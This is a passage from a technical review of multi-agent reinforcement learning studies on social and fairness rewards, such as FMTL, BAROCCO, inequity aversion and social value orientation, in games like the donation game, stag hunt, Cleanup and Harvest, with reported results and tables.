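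Chance plays a part in reaching this point. While the partner always defects, the FMTL learner's response to cooperation doesn't affect either reward, so nothing directs the search toward a higher p. p can rise only if the learner accepts a strategy for another reason and that strategy happens to have a higher p. The learner keeps accepting new strategies because it alternates between its two goals. A selfish learner offered the same series of changes would have rejected all of them.

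McAvoy and colleagues also prove that a pair can't settle permanently at mutual defection if one agent's objective is to raise the total payoff and cooperating alone raises it. In the donation game, cooperating alone raises the total from 0 to 1. But in this report's first stag hunt, hunting the stag alone lowers the total from 2 to −2, and in games of that kind even two FMTL learners can get stuck at mutual defection.

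### Which parts of the rule matter

Neither goal works alone. McAvoy and colleagues repeated the donation game simulations with simpler learners, each paired with a selfish one:

- **A learner that only tries to raise the total** tends to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner exploits it in most runs. Its p and q are then both 1, so the partner loses nothing by defecting.
- **A learner that only tries to close the gap** usually ends up with the same reward as its partner, but both rewards are often low. Mutual defection already satisfies this goal.
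- **A learner that combines fairness with its own reward**, instead of the total, does about as badly as a selfish learner. It has no reason to make the first costly offer.

A fixed social weight of 0.5 makes cooperation dominant in a single round, but it leaves the agent open to exploitation both there and in the repeated game. In the first of these results, the agent raised its own reward by caring about the total reward and withdrawing that concern when its partner got too far ahead.

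The value of σ matters too. The researchers tried 100 values for each game and generally chose the one that gave the FMTL learner the highest average reward against a selfish partner. This gives FMTL an advantage over selfish learning, which they did not tune in the same way. They report similar results with a single value of 0.25 in all their main examples, so tuning probably accounts for only part of the difference. FMTL also must be modified when the agents' positions differ. In a game where one agent's cooperation is worth 2 to its partner and the other's is worth 5, equal rewards are no longer a good measure of fairness, so the researchers had the learner compare its reward with what it would earn if the agents swapped strategies. More than 99% of pairs then reached a fair and efficient outcome.

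### Results in other games

The table below gives the share of pairs that reached the highest possible total reward in each game. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Two selfish learners | One FMTL learner, one selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% |
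| Prisoner's dilemma where cooperating alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt where hunting alone raises the total | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt where hunting alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift game where taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% |
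| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% |

These percentages concern the group return, but in every game more than 99% of pairs with an FMTL learner also split the total about equally, so the FMTL learner earned about half of it. In the first six games, that was more on average than a selfish learner earned in the same position.

Selfish learning performs well in the last two games. In a snowdrift game, each agent would rather cooperate alone than have both defect, but it does best when only its partner cooperates. In the hero game, the agents do best by choosing different actions, and the one that cooperates gets more. Two selfish learners usually find an efficient outcome in these games, but often one of them permanently gets the larger share. In the snowdrift game where taking turns is best, one agent may earn 9 in every round and the other 0. With an FMTL learner, the pair takes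 turns and each averages 4.5 per round. A selfish agent that is equally likely to get either share also earns 4.5 on average, so FMTL makes its reward more predictable without raising it.

FMTL can also help when cooperation is already in each agent's interest. In a game with R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, over 99% of pairs of selfish learners cooperated in every round and earned 1 each. When one learner in the pair used FMTL, over 99% of pairs took turns and earned 1.25 each.

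### How long the investment takes to pay off

An FMTL learner starts by giving something away, so its advantage depends on when we measure its reward. McAvoy and colleagues calculated the average reward of each kind of learner against each kind of partner after n learning steps, then used these averages as the payoffs in the replicator equation, a simple model of evolution. A learning rule becomes more common if its average reward is above the population's average, and less common if below. Evolution in this model acts only on objective reward, though one of the rules maximises something else.

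The outcome in the donation game depends on n:

| Learning steps before selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over, although a population of FMTL learners would earn more |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even if it is rare at the start |

With a long horizon, FMTL spread through a population in which only one learner in a thousand used it at the start, even though a selfish learner earned at least as much as its FMTL partner in every game studied. FMTL could spread because evolution in this model depends on how well each rule does against the same mix of partners, not on which member of a pair earns more. Against a selfish partner, an FMTL learner eventually earns nearly 1 and a selfish learner only about 0.06. Against an FMTL partner, both eventually earn nearly 1.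 Selfish learners do well only when they meet someone who does not learn selfishly, and there are few such partners while selfishness is common.

With a long enough horizon, FMTL also took over in the other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts, and the snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best. In the remaining snowdrift game and the hero game, the long-run competition was nearly neutral, but selfish learning had a clear advantage over shorter periods because FMTL took longer to settle. Across the games, FMTL gained a decisive advantage only where selfish pairs often ended up with a low combined payoff.

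The model pairs learners at random and keeps each pair together while they learn. The researchers calculate that FMTL would do even better if agents mostly interacted with a few neighbours, because FMTL learners could then benefit from each other. But the model includes only FMTL and selfish learning, so it shows that FMTL can replace selfish learning but not whether a third rule could exploit FMTL.

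### Human players against a fixed program

McAvoy and colleagues also looked for signs that people consider fairness when they learn. They reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent they did not know was a computer program. Each round paid €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.50 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

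Some students faced a strongly generous program and others a strongly extortionate one. With either program, students always earned more by cooperating more, gaining a third of a cent for each extra cent their cooperation earned the program. A student who always cooperated with the generous program earned €0.30 per round, the same as the program. A student who always cooperated with the extortionate program would earn about €0.19 per round, while the program earned about €0.37. Mutual defection gave each of them €0.10.

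A selfish learner should learn to cooperate with either program, and simulated ones did. Simulated FMTL learners learned to cooperate fully only with the generous program. The students behaved more like the FMTL learners. They cooperated 31.3% of the time with both programs in the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one.

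This is good evidence against purely selfish learning, but only 28 of the 60 participants faced these two programs. With milder versions of the programs, the difference was smaller (64.8% against 39.5% over the whole game) and not statistically significant. It disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer. The results don't show that the students used a rule like FMTL. Students who simply returned good treatment would have produced a similar pattern, because the generous program always cooperated after a student did, while the extortionate one often defected.

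The students' refusal to cooperate with the extortionate program also lowered their own objective reward. The program's strategy was fixed, so their refusal could not make it less extortionate. Against an opponent that learns, the same refusal could have raised their objective reward overall, as it does for an FMTL learner with a selfish partner.

### Selfish learners who meet many partners

The case for FMTL rests on how badly selfish learners do together, which depends on whether they stay in fixed pairs. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022) studied selfish gradient learners in a population where interactions may be brief and each agent learns from encounters with many partners. They found that these conditions can reverse the course of learning seen in stable pairs. When agents have some flexibility in choosing partners, an entire large population of selfish learners can reach the best possible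 rewards in repeated social dilemmas, and the number of learning steps each agent needs stays finite as the population grows.

The researchers add that having many partners does not always improve outcomes. Where it does, an agent gains much less by caring about others, because selfish learners already reach the outcome that FMTL was meant to achieve. Brief encounters may also weaken the mechanism behind FMTL. A learner that gives up reward to help one partner may have moved on before that partner learns to reciprocate, so the benefit goes to the next agent the partner meets.

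The 6% figure is therefore a fair baseline for two selfish learners who adapt only to each other, but not a sound basis for predicting what selfish learners will do in a large population. Wolfe and Plotkin's population simulations, described earlier, support the same conclusion for selfish learners with different learning rates.

### A bias toward cooperation without concern for the partner

An agent can also gain from cooperating more than its own reward estimates recommend without taking any account of its partner's reward. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studies agents that use Q-learning, with one value for cooperation and one for defection. A standard Q-learner chooses the action with the higher value, apart from occasional random experiments. Compte's agents add a fixed bonus b to the value of cooperation, so they cooperate when

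Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect).

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays 2.5 and cooperating with a defector pays −0.5. Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each combination of biases, starting from values that favoured defection. Each agent's average objective reward was as follows:

| Agent 1's bias | Agent 2's bias | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Rounds in which both cooperate |
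|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

A bias of 0.04 raises agent 1's own reward by 25% even if its partner has no bias. Without any bias, both agents spend long periods defecting. If one tries cooperating during such a period, it gets −0.5 and becomes less likely to try again, while its partner gets 2.5 and becomes more likely to defect. They can escape only if both happen to cooperate at the same time. A small bias makes these periods rarer and shorter. With a bias of 0.08, agent 1 cooperates so readily that its unbiased partner learns to defect against it about half the time.

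If each agent could choose its own bias from the five values Compte tested, both choosing 0.04 would be an equilibrium, as would both choosing 0.06. As in Bester and Güth's game, a moderate departure from the naive rule benefits the agent, while a larger one mainly benefits its partner. The incentive to adopt a bias can be much weaker if agents learn more slowly. When cooperating with a defector paid 0.5 instead of −0.5 and the simulations ran for 100,000 rounds, unbiased agents escaped from defection often enough on their own that neither gained by adding a bias.

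Given these results, an agent's higher objective reward is weaker evidence that caring itself is valuable. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a small bonus for cooperating can produce much of the gain without the agent knowing its partner's rewards. However, the designer has to know in advance which action to favour. A bonus for cooperating would not have taught agents to take turns in games where that is best, whereas FMTL learners discovered this from the two agents' rewards.

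Compte also applied the method to two competing firms that set prices. Unbiased firms charged the lowest available price, which was also the competitive one, about 60% of the time. Each firm could raise its own profit with a bias toward higher prices. Both firms then earn more objective reward, but their customers lose money, and neither firm's reward includes that loss.

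## When does caring about others cost an agent its own reward?

In a single round of the donation game, an agent with a social weight of 0.5 cooperates with a selfish partner and earns an objective reward of −1, where a selfish agent would have earned 0. But the agent learns from its subjective reward, which is 0.5, so cooperating was the better choice by that measure.

In a single round of the donation game, a selfish partner has no reason to respond to an agent's help. Caring raised an agent's own reward in the earlier games because the partner did have a reason to respond. A selfish partner joins a reliable hunter in the stag hunt, returns extra effort in Bester and Güth's game, and loses an FMTL learner's help if it keeps defecting in the repeated donation game.

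The agent loses the same amount of reward when its partner is prosocial, since it earns 1 but would earn 2 if it alone were selfish. Each agent gains reward from its partner's prosocial preference and loses reward from its own once the weight on that preference passes the threshold of 1/3.

### Exploitation by selfish learners

Playing the game repeatedly doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired Q-learners with different rewards in three repeated games. Every learner could see both agents' previous moves, so it could in principle learn to reciprocate. Some learners were selfish, and the others had one of five moral rewards:

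- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both agents' payoffs, which is equivalent to α = 0.5.
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating, whatever the partner does.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
- **Mixed:** equality and kindness in equal parts, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

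Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Selfish learners always ended up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners ended up cooperating with every partner, so selfish learners exploited them in every run.

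The table gives average objective rewards per round at the end of training, calculated from the payoffs and the reported frequency of each outcome. "Cooperative" refers to the four kinds of learner that always cooperated. Some values are ranges because the researchers do not state the exact frequency of every outcome.

| Game | Cooperative learner with a selfish partner | Its selfish partner | Each of two selfish learners | Each of two cooperative learners |
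|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (chicken) | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.0–3.6 | 4 |
| Stag hunt | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.3–3.9 | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative learner with a selfish partner earned half what a selfish learner would have earned in its place. The group return was still higher, at 5 instead of 4, so a researcher who looked only at the total would count this as an improvement.

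The results for the other two games are less reliable because the selfish learners often failed to find their best response. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent whose partner always cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, but the selfish learners still cooperated in over 40% of runs. In the stag hunt, an agent with such a partner gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, but the selfish learners defected in up to 43% of runs. Better learning would probably increase exploitation in the volunteer's dilemma and reduce it in the stag hunt.

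### Why some conditional rewards fail to protect

The deontological reward penalises defection only against a partner that has just cooperated. After a partner defects, both actions bring a reward of 0, so the agent gains nothing by defecting in return. The learner's value estimates start at 0 and stay equal for both actions in this situation, so its constant cooperation probably results from how the program breaks ties. To protect itself reliably, an agent needs a subjective reward that favours withdrawing cooperation from a defector. Tennant and colleagues leave rewards for punishing defectors to future work.

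The equality reward favours defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives payoffs of 1 and 4 and an equality reward of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, while defecting gives equal payoffs and a reward of 1. Against a cooperator, the equality reward is 1 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. An equality learner therefore does best by matching its partner's move. With a selfish partner, it always ended in mutual defection and earned a game payoff of 2, the same as a selfish learner would have earned there.

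However, mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality learners ended up defecting on each other in half the runs. Equality learners also exploited the cooperative learners in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute these results to incomplete learning, because equality learners slowly became fully cooperative when trained for longer.

Adding some concern for equality to a kind agent doesn't necessarily stop it from cooperating with a defector. Against a defector, a mixed learner that weights equality and kindness equally gets a subjective reward of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for defecting. Defecting becomes better only when equality has more than 62.5% of the weight. In the experiments, the mixed learner behaved almost exactly like the kindness learner, and only very high weights on equality made it more defensive.

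### Predicting a defector and helping it anyway

An agent may still cooperate when it predicts that its partner will defect. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that predict their partner's next move from the history of play. The agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Here, this is mainly the negative of the expected payoff, with a fixed weight on the partner's payoff that works like α.

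The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. When both agents had the same weight, mutual cooperation rose from about 20% of rounds at a weight of 0.3 to 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

When two agents gave different weights to each other's reward, the agent with the lower weight earned more, and the gap widened as the difference in weights grew. In 25 runs of 100 rounds, agents with a weight of 0.6 earned almost 0 per round and their selfish partners almost 5, a gap of 4.99. Two selfish agents earned 1 each, so caring about a selfish partner reduced an agent's own reward by about 1 per round and raised the partner's by about 4.

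In another test, an agent with a weight of 0.6 faced a program that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and earned 0 per round. It cooperated in at least 97% of rounds with every fixed strategy tested. Only tit-for-tat led to a good result for both sides, with each earning 2.98 per round.

With the payoffs from the earlier example, an agent that simply weighs the two players' payoffs needs α above 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 0.2 to cooperate with a defector. The agent therefore has more reason to help its partner when it predicts that the partner will defect and exploit it.

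Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent adjust its weight according to how much it thinks its partner cares, but have not implemented this. They found that planning further ahead helps when the partner reciprocates. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in 95% when it planned two rounds ahead. Its own payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

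### Self-sacrifice

An agent can also lose out when its partner cares just as much as it does, if the group gains from an arrangement that leaves one agent with very little. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because letting others pass lowers the average arrival time.

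They isolate the problem by adding a third action to a prisoner's dilemma. Only agent 2 can choose it:

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 5 | 15, 0 | 21, 0 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0, 15 | 10, 10 | 21, 0 |

If agent 2 switches from mutual cooperation to sacrifice, the group return rises from 20 to 21, but agent 2's own reward falls from 10 to 0.

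Ivanov and colleagues gave both agents the same subjective reward, (1 − λ) · own + λ · (the sum of both rewards). For two agents, λ is the θ used earlier, so the equivalent social weight is α = λ/(1 + λ). They trained Q-learners for 100,000 rounds at each value of λ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1:

| λ | Equivalent α | Learned behaviour | Objective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 0–0.23 | Both defect | 5, 5 |
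| 0.4–0.8 | 0.29–0.44 | Both cooperate | 10, 10 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.47–0.50 | Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 sacrifices | 21, 0 |

Agent 2 does best with an intermediate weight. At the highest weights it earns less than it would if both agents were selfish, while agent 1 earns more than in any other outcome of the game.

An agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses 5 and gives its partner 10, so cooperation should require λ above 0.5. If agent 2 sacrifices instead of cooperating, it loses 10 and agent 1 gains 11, so sacrifice should require λ above about 0.91. The learned thresholds are slightly lower than these calculated values, and at λ = 0.4 the agents cooperated even though defecting would have given them more subjective reward. The experiment supports the order of the three outcomes better than the exact weights at which behaviour changes.

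Agent 2 can therefore give up 10 of its own reward to raise the group's total by only 1, even when α is below 0.5, the limit that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend.

### BAROCCO

Ivanov and colleagues propose an algorithm called BAROCCO, which trains two estimates for each agent, one of its own future reward and one of how its actions affect the group's welfare. The agent acts on a weighted average of the two. If group welfare is the sum of rewards, this is mathematically equivalent to training on a mixed reward. Keeping the estimates separate lets researchers train the group estimate with methods that work out each agent's contribution to a team.

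BAROCCO also measures group welfare using each agent's expected long-term return instead of the rewards at a single step. This matters when the designer wants to maximise the lowest return in the group. Suppose a controller can give a reward of 1 to only one of two agents at each step. The lower reward is then 0 at every step, whichever agent it chooses. Over two steps, taking turns gives each agent 1, while favouring one agent leaves the other with 0. An algorithm can therefore learn to take turns if it compares long-term returns, but not if it looks for equal rewards at each step.

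The researchers tested BAROCCO in Eldorado, where two agents search for food and water. An agent gets 1 for surviving 1,000 steps and −1 for dying earlier. Attacking the other agent steals some of its supplies. In one version of the experiment, the agents learned with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of how good its results are:

- **Selfish agents** kept attacking each other and survived for about 800 steps on average.
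- **Agents that maximised the sum of returns** had a higher average lifetime, but one agent took all the resources and accounted for most of it.
- **Agents that maximised the lower return** both survived for close to the full 1,000 steps.
- **Agents that gave λ = 0.5 to the sum** also both learned to survive, and had the best performance of all the weights tested with the sum.

In a version with Q-learning, both agents survived when they maximised the sum. Self-sacrifice therefore depends on how agents learn as well as on their rewards.

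Training agents directly on the sum of both agents' rewards at each step worked very badly in the actor-critic version. The agent that died first avoided the penalty for its partner's death, so the agents raced to die early, which harmed them both.

In Harvest, a five-agent version of Commons Harvest, selfish agents collected about 200 apples in total per episode, while BAROCCO agents that maximised the sum of returns collected more than 800. Maximising the lowest return gave a slightly smaller total but a more even distribution. Reducing λ also lowered the total. In the Q-learning version, λ = 0.9 gave slightly fewer apples than λ = 1 but a considerably fairer distribution.

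In Harvest, agents trained simply on the summed reward collected the most apples, outperforming those trained with BAROCCO. Each experiment had only three runs, and the researchers scored them mainly by group totals and an index of inequality. The results are therefore better evidence that BAROCCO can prevent extreme inequality than that a particular agent earns more by using it.

### Unequal burdens

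In larger groups, caring about everyone's reward can leave the same agents doing all the work that earns no reward. As a comparison for a different method, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents, each on its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards. They searched values of η between 0 and 2, and 0.85 gave the highest group return in both Cleanup (the river-cleaning game) and Harvest.

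In Cleanup, each apple is worth 1 to the agent that collects it, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In every solution with a group return above 20, at least one agent had a return of zero or less. Earlier work on the game had reached a group return of 275, so 20 is a low threshold. The researchers conclude that the agents settle into solutions in which some never receive any reward.

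An agent would accept this because of the weight it gives to others' rewards. With η = 0.85, an apple it collects itself is worth only 0.15 more to it than one another agent collects, so it will give up an apple if this lets the others collect about 1.2 more. Cleaning can easily meet that condition, and nothing in the reward makes the agents take turns.

A cleaner that earns 0 may not earn much less than a member of a selfish group, because there are few apples when nobody cleans. But it gets none of the apples that its work makes possible. Whether caring lowers the agent's own reward therefore depends on whether we compare it with a member of a selfish group or with a selfish agent among cleaners.

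Standard measures of equality can hide an agent that earns nothing. Jaques and colleagues report group returns multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, an index that is 0 when everyone earns the same. Suppose four agents earn 25 each and the fifth earns nothing. G is then 0.2, so the adjusted score is 80 out of a possible 100. The lowest individual return, 0, shows the problem more clearly.

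In Harvest, group return can rise because one agent fails to collect apples. Jaques and colleagues found runs in which one agent never learned to do so, which made it easier for the others to avoid overharvesting. They excluded those runs from their main results.

### Which remedies address which failures

Capping the social weight λ can prevent self-sacrifice. In Ivanov and colleagues' matrix game, any λ between 0.4 and 0.8 produced cooperation without sacrifice, and in Eldorado an intermediate weight restored the exploited agent's survival. But the right cap depends on the game, and in Harvest a lower weight reduced the group return.

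A cap on the weight α is less useful against exploitation. In the donation game, an agent cooperates with both cooperators and defectors once α is above 1/3, so no weight makes it cooperate only with cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma that Albarracin and colleagues used, every weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with cooperators also makes it cooperate with defectors.

With other payoffs, an agent with a fixed weight α can treat cooperators and defectors differently. In one of McAvoy and colleagues' games, mutual cooperation gives each agent 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent will cooperate with a cooperator if α is above 0.2, but with a defector only if α is above 0.6. An agent with α = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, without a separate rule for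 withdrawing its concern.

When a fixed weight on others' rewards can't prevent exploitation, conditional concern is the better remedy. The strongest evidence comes from FMTL, which raised the learner's own objective reward against selfish learners, whereas a version that pursued only the group total was usually exploited. The equality learner's results against selfish partners also support this. Conditional concern needs repeated interaction or some other way to learn about a partner before acting, so it can't help an agent that meets a stranger for a single round.

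Choosing partners is another way to make cooperation conditional. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), 16 learners see one another's latest moves and choose whom to play. In these experiments, certain moral agents could steer selfish ones toward cooperation. Although an agent can avoid choosing a defector, it can't stop a defector from choosing it.

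A fairness term addresses both self-sacrifice and unequal burdens because it lowers the value of a large total reward when one agent gets very little. BAROCCO's results with the lowest individual return support this in Eldorado and Harvest, but Ivanov and colleagues did not test it in Cleanup, where the division of labour makes unequal burdens hardest to avoid. Reward exchange is a more direct solution in that game because it gives the cleaner a share of what the others collect. A fairness term can also limit exploitation if it outweighs the agent's other reasons to cooperate, but it must be combined with concern for the total, since under fairness alone mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation.

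## What do social rewards achieve in larger environments?

Cooperating takes a single action in a matrix game but a long sequence of moves in a larger environment. An agent has to discover which sequences amount to cooperation, and most of the moves bring no immediate reward. Researchers have tested many social rewards in two such environments, Cleanup and Harvest. Some made groups far more productive, but few studies measure what an individual agent gains or loses by having a social reward.

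### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a grid, usually with five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a small area around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. It can also give up 1 to fire a beam that takes 50 from another agent.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of the apples, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts with waste just above that level, so no agent can earn anything until someone cleans the river. The clean river is a public good because everyone benefits from it, but whoever cleans it has to spend time away from the orchard.

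In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked, because an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' 2018 version, the chance of regrowth at each step is 0.5% with one other apple close by, 2% with two, and 5% with three or more. On average, an apple takes 200 steps to return with one apple nearby and 20 with three or more. The group collects most if everyone leaves some apples, but each agent is tempted to take them before the others do.

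To check that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues changed the environments so that some agents had to cooperate and others had to defect. Cooperators in Harvest could not pick apples in sparse areas, and defectors in Cleanup could not clean. They then compared the reward one agent earned by cooperating with the reward it earned by defecting, for each number of other cooperators. In both games, agents earned more reward when all of them cooperated than when all of them defected, but an individual could often earn more by defecting.

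### Envy and guilt

The reward that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents comes from an economic model of people who dislike inequality. For agent i in a group of N, the subjective reward at each step is

own reward − A/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − B/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The weight A penalises an agent for being behind, which the researchers compare to envy, and B penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. The penalties compare smoothed rewards, because two agents rarely eat apples at exactly the same moment. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward e shrinks by a fixed factor and then increases by whatever the agent has just earned.

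The strongest results came with A = 5 and B = 0.05. Suppose one agent has picked apples quickly and has a smoothed reward of 10, while the other four have 2 each. At every step, B = 0.05 lowers the quick agent's subjective reward by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and A = 5 lowers each slower agent's by 5 × 8/4 = 10. If a slower agent fines the quick one, its own smoothed reward falls from 2 to 1 and the quick agent's falls from 10 to −40. The agent that issued the fine is now 1 behind each of the other three slower agents, so its envy penalty falls from 10 to 3.75. Envy can therefore make punishment worthwhile for an agent that gains no apples from it.

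In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to keep the river clean and earned a large group return, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining someone does not make cleaning more attractive.

The pattern reversed in Harvest. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it, while a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a poor guide in Harvest because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. Fines come at the moment of overharvesting. They are also very wasteful, because each one lowers the group return by the value of 51 apples.

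Hughes and colleagues use a simplified calculation to help explain why guilt needs many participants. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, a defector earns s(d − c) more than the average, and guilt reduces its subjective reward by B·s(d − c). Cooperating is the better choice when B·s exceeds 1, so with B = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. (B applies here to payoffs over a whole period, so it is not comparable to the 0.05 above.) Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest.

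When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that the penalties work partly by giving an agent an early signal of damage that its own objective reward would reflect only much later.

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt led to cooperation only when the whole group had it. They also tested individual behaviour more directly in a two-room game. One agent started with all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other agent. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although this could only lower their own objective reward. In another version, the poorer agent could destroy the richer agent's remaining apples. Envious agents did this although they gained no objective reward.

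### A target for how rewards are divided

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a social value orientation, which they define as a target for the division of rewards between itself and the others. They express a division as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

An agent that earns the same as the others' average has an angle of 45°. If it earns three times as much, the angle is about 18°, and if it earns a third as much, about 72°. The subjective reward is then

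own reward − w · |target angle − actual angle|,

where w sets the strength of the preference.

Unlike a social weight of 0.5, a target of 45° makes the social term reward a particular division but not a larger total, because the angle stays the same if everyone's reward doubles. By this formula, an agent with a target of 0° loses subjective reward whenever the others earn something, which makes it mildly competitive rather than purely selfish.

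The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once an agent takes its last apple. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target. In mixed ones, targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Equality in the table is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

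| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
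| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform 90° populations earned a lot in total, but a small minority of agents received most of it. Although every agent's target gives all the reward to others, some agents still have to eat the apples. Most agents settled into supporting the group, while a few specialised in collecting.

The median return shows what a typical agent earned. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, even though the uniform populations had the higher average total. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. McKee and colleagues conclude that populations with diverse preferences learn better and more general policies.

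The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it appears from these figures. Mixed and uniform populations share only one average target, 45°, where the mixed ones did only slightly better in both games. The most successful mixed populations averaged 75°, but the researchers trained no uniform populations at 75°, so the mixed populations' success could come from a high but not extreme target rather than the variation around it. Among mixed populations, greater variation slightly raised the median in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no significant effect in Cleanup.

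McKee and colleagues then looked at individual agents in one mixed population per game, with each population's targets averaging 75°. Agents with higher targets were less likely to take the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from others, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

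The more prosocial agents also received a smaller share of their population's rewards. When two agents' targets differed by 10°, their actual angles differed by about 15° in HarvestPatch and 21° in Cleanup. An agent whose angle rises from 45° to 60°, for example, goes from earning as much as the others' average to earning 58% of it. The more prosocial agents might not have earned more with a lower target, though, because their restraint may have kept alive the patches they ate from.

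### Agents with unequal opportunities

Rewards that compare agents' earnings can work badly when the agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested inequity aversion and a 45° social value orientation in a ten-agent version of Harvest. Half the agents earned 1.5 per apple and the other half earned 0.5. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

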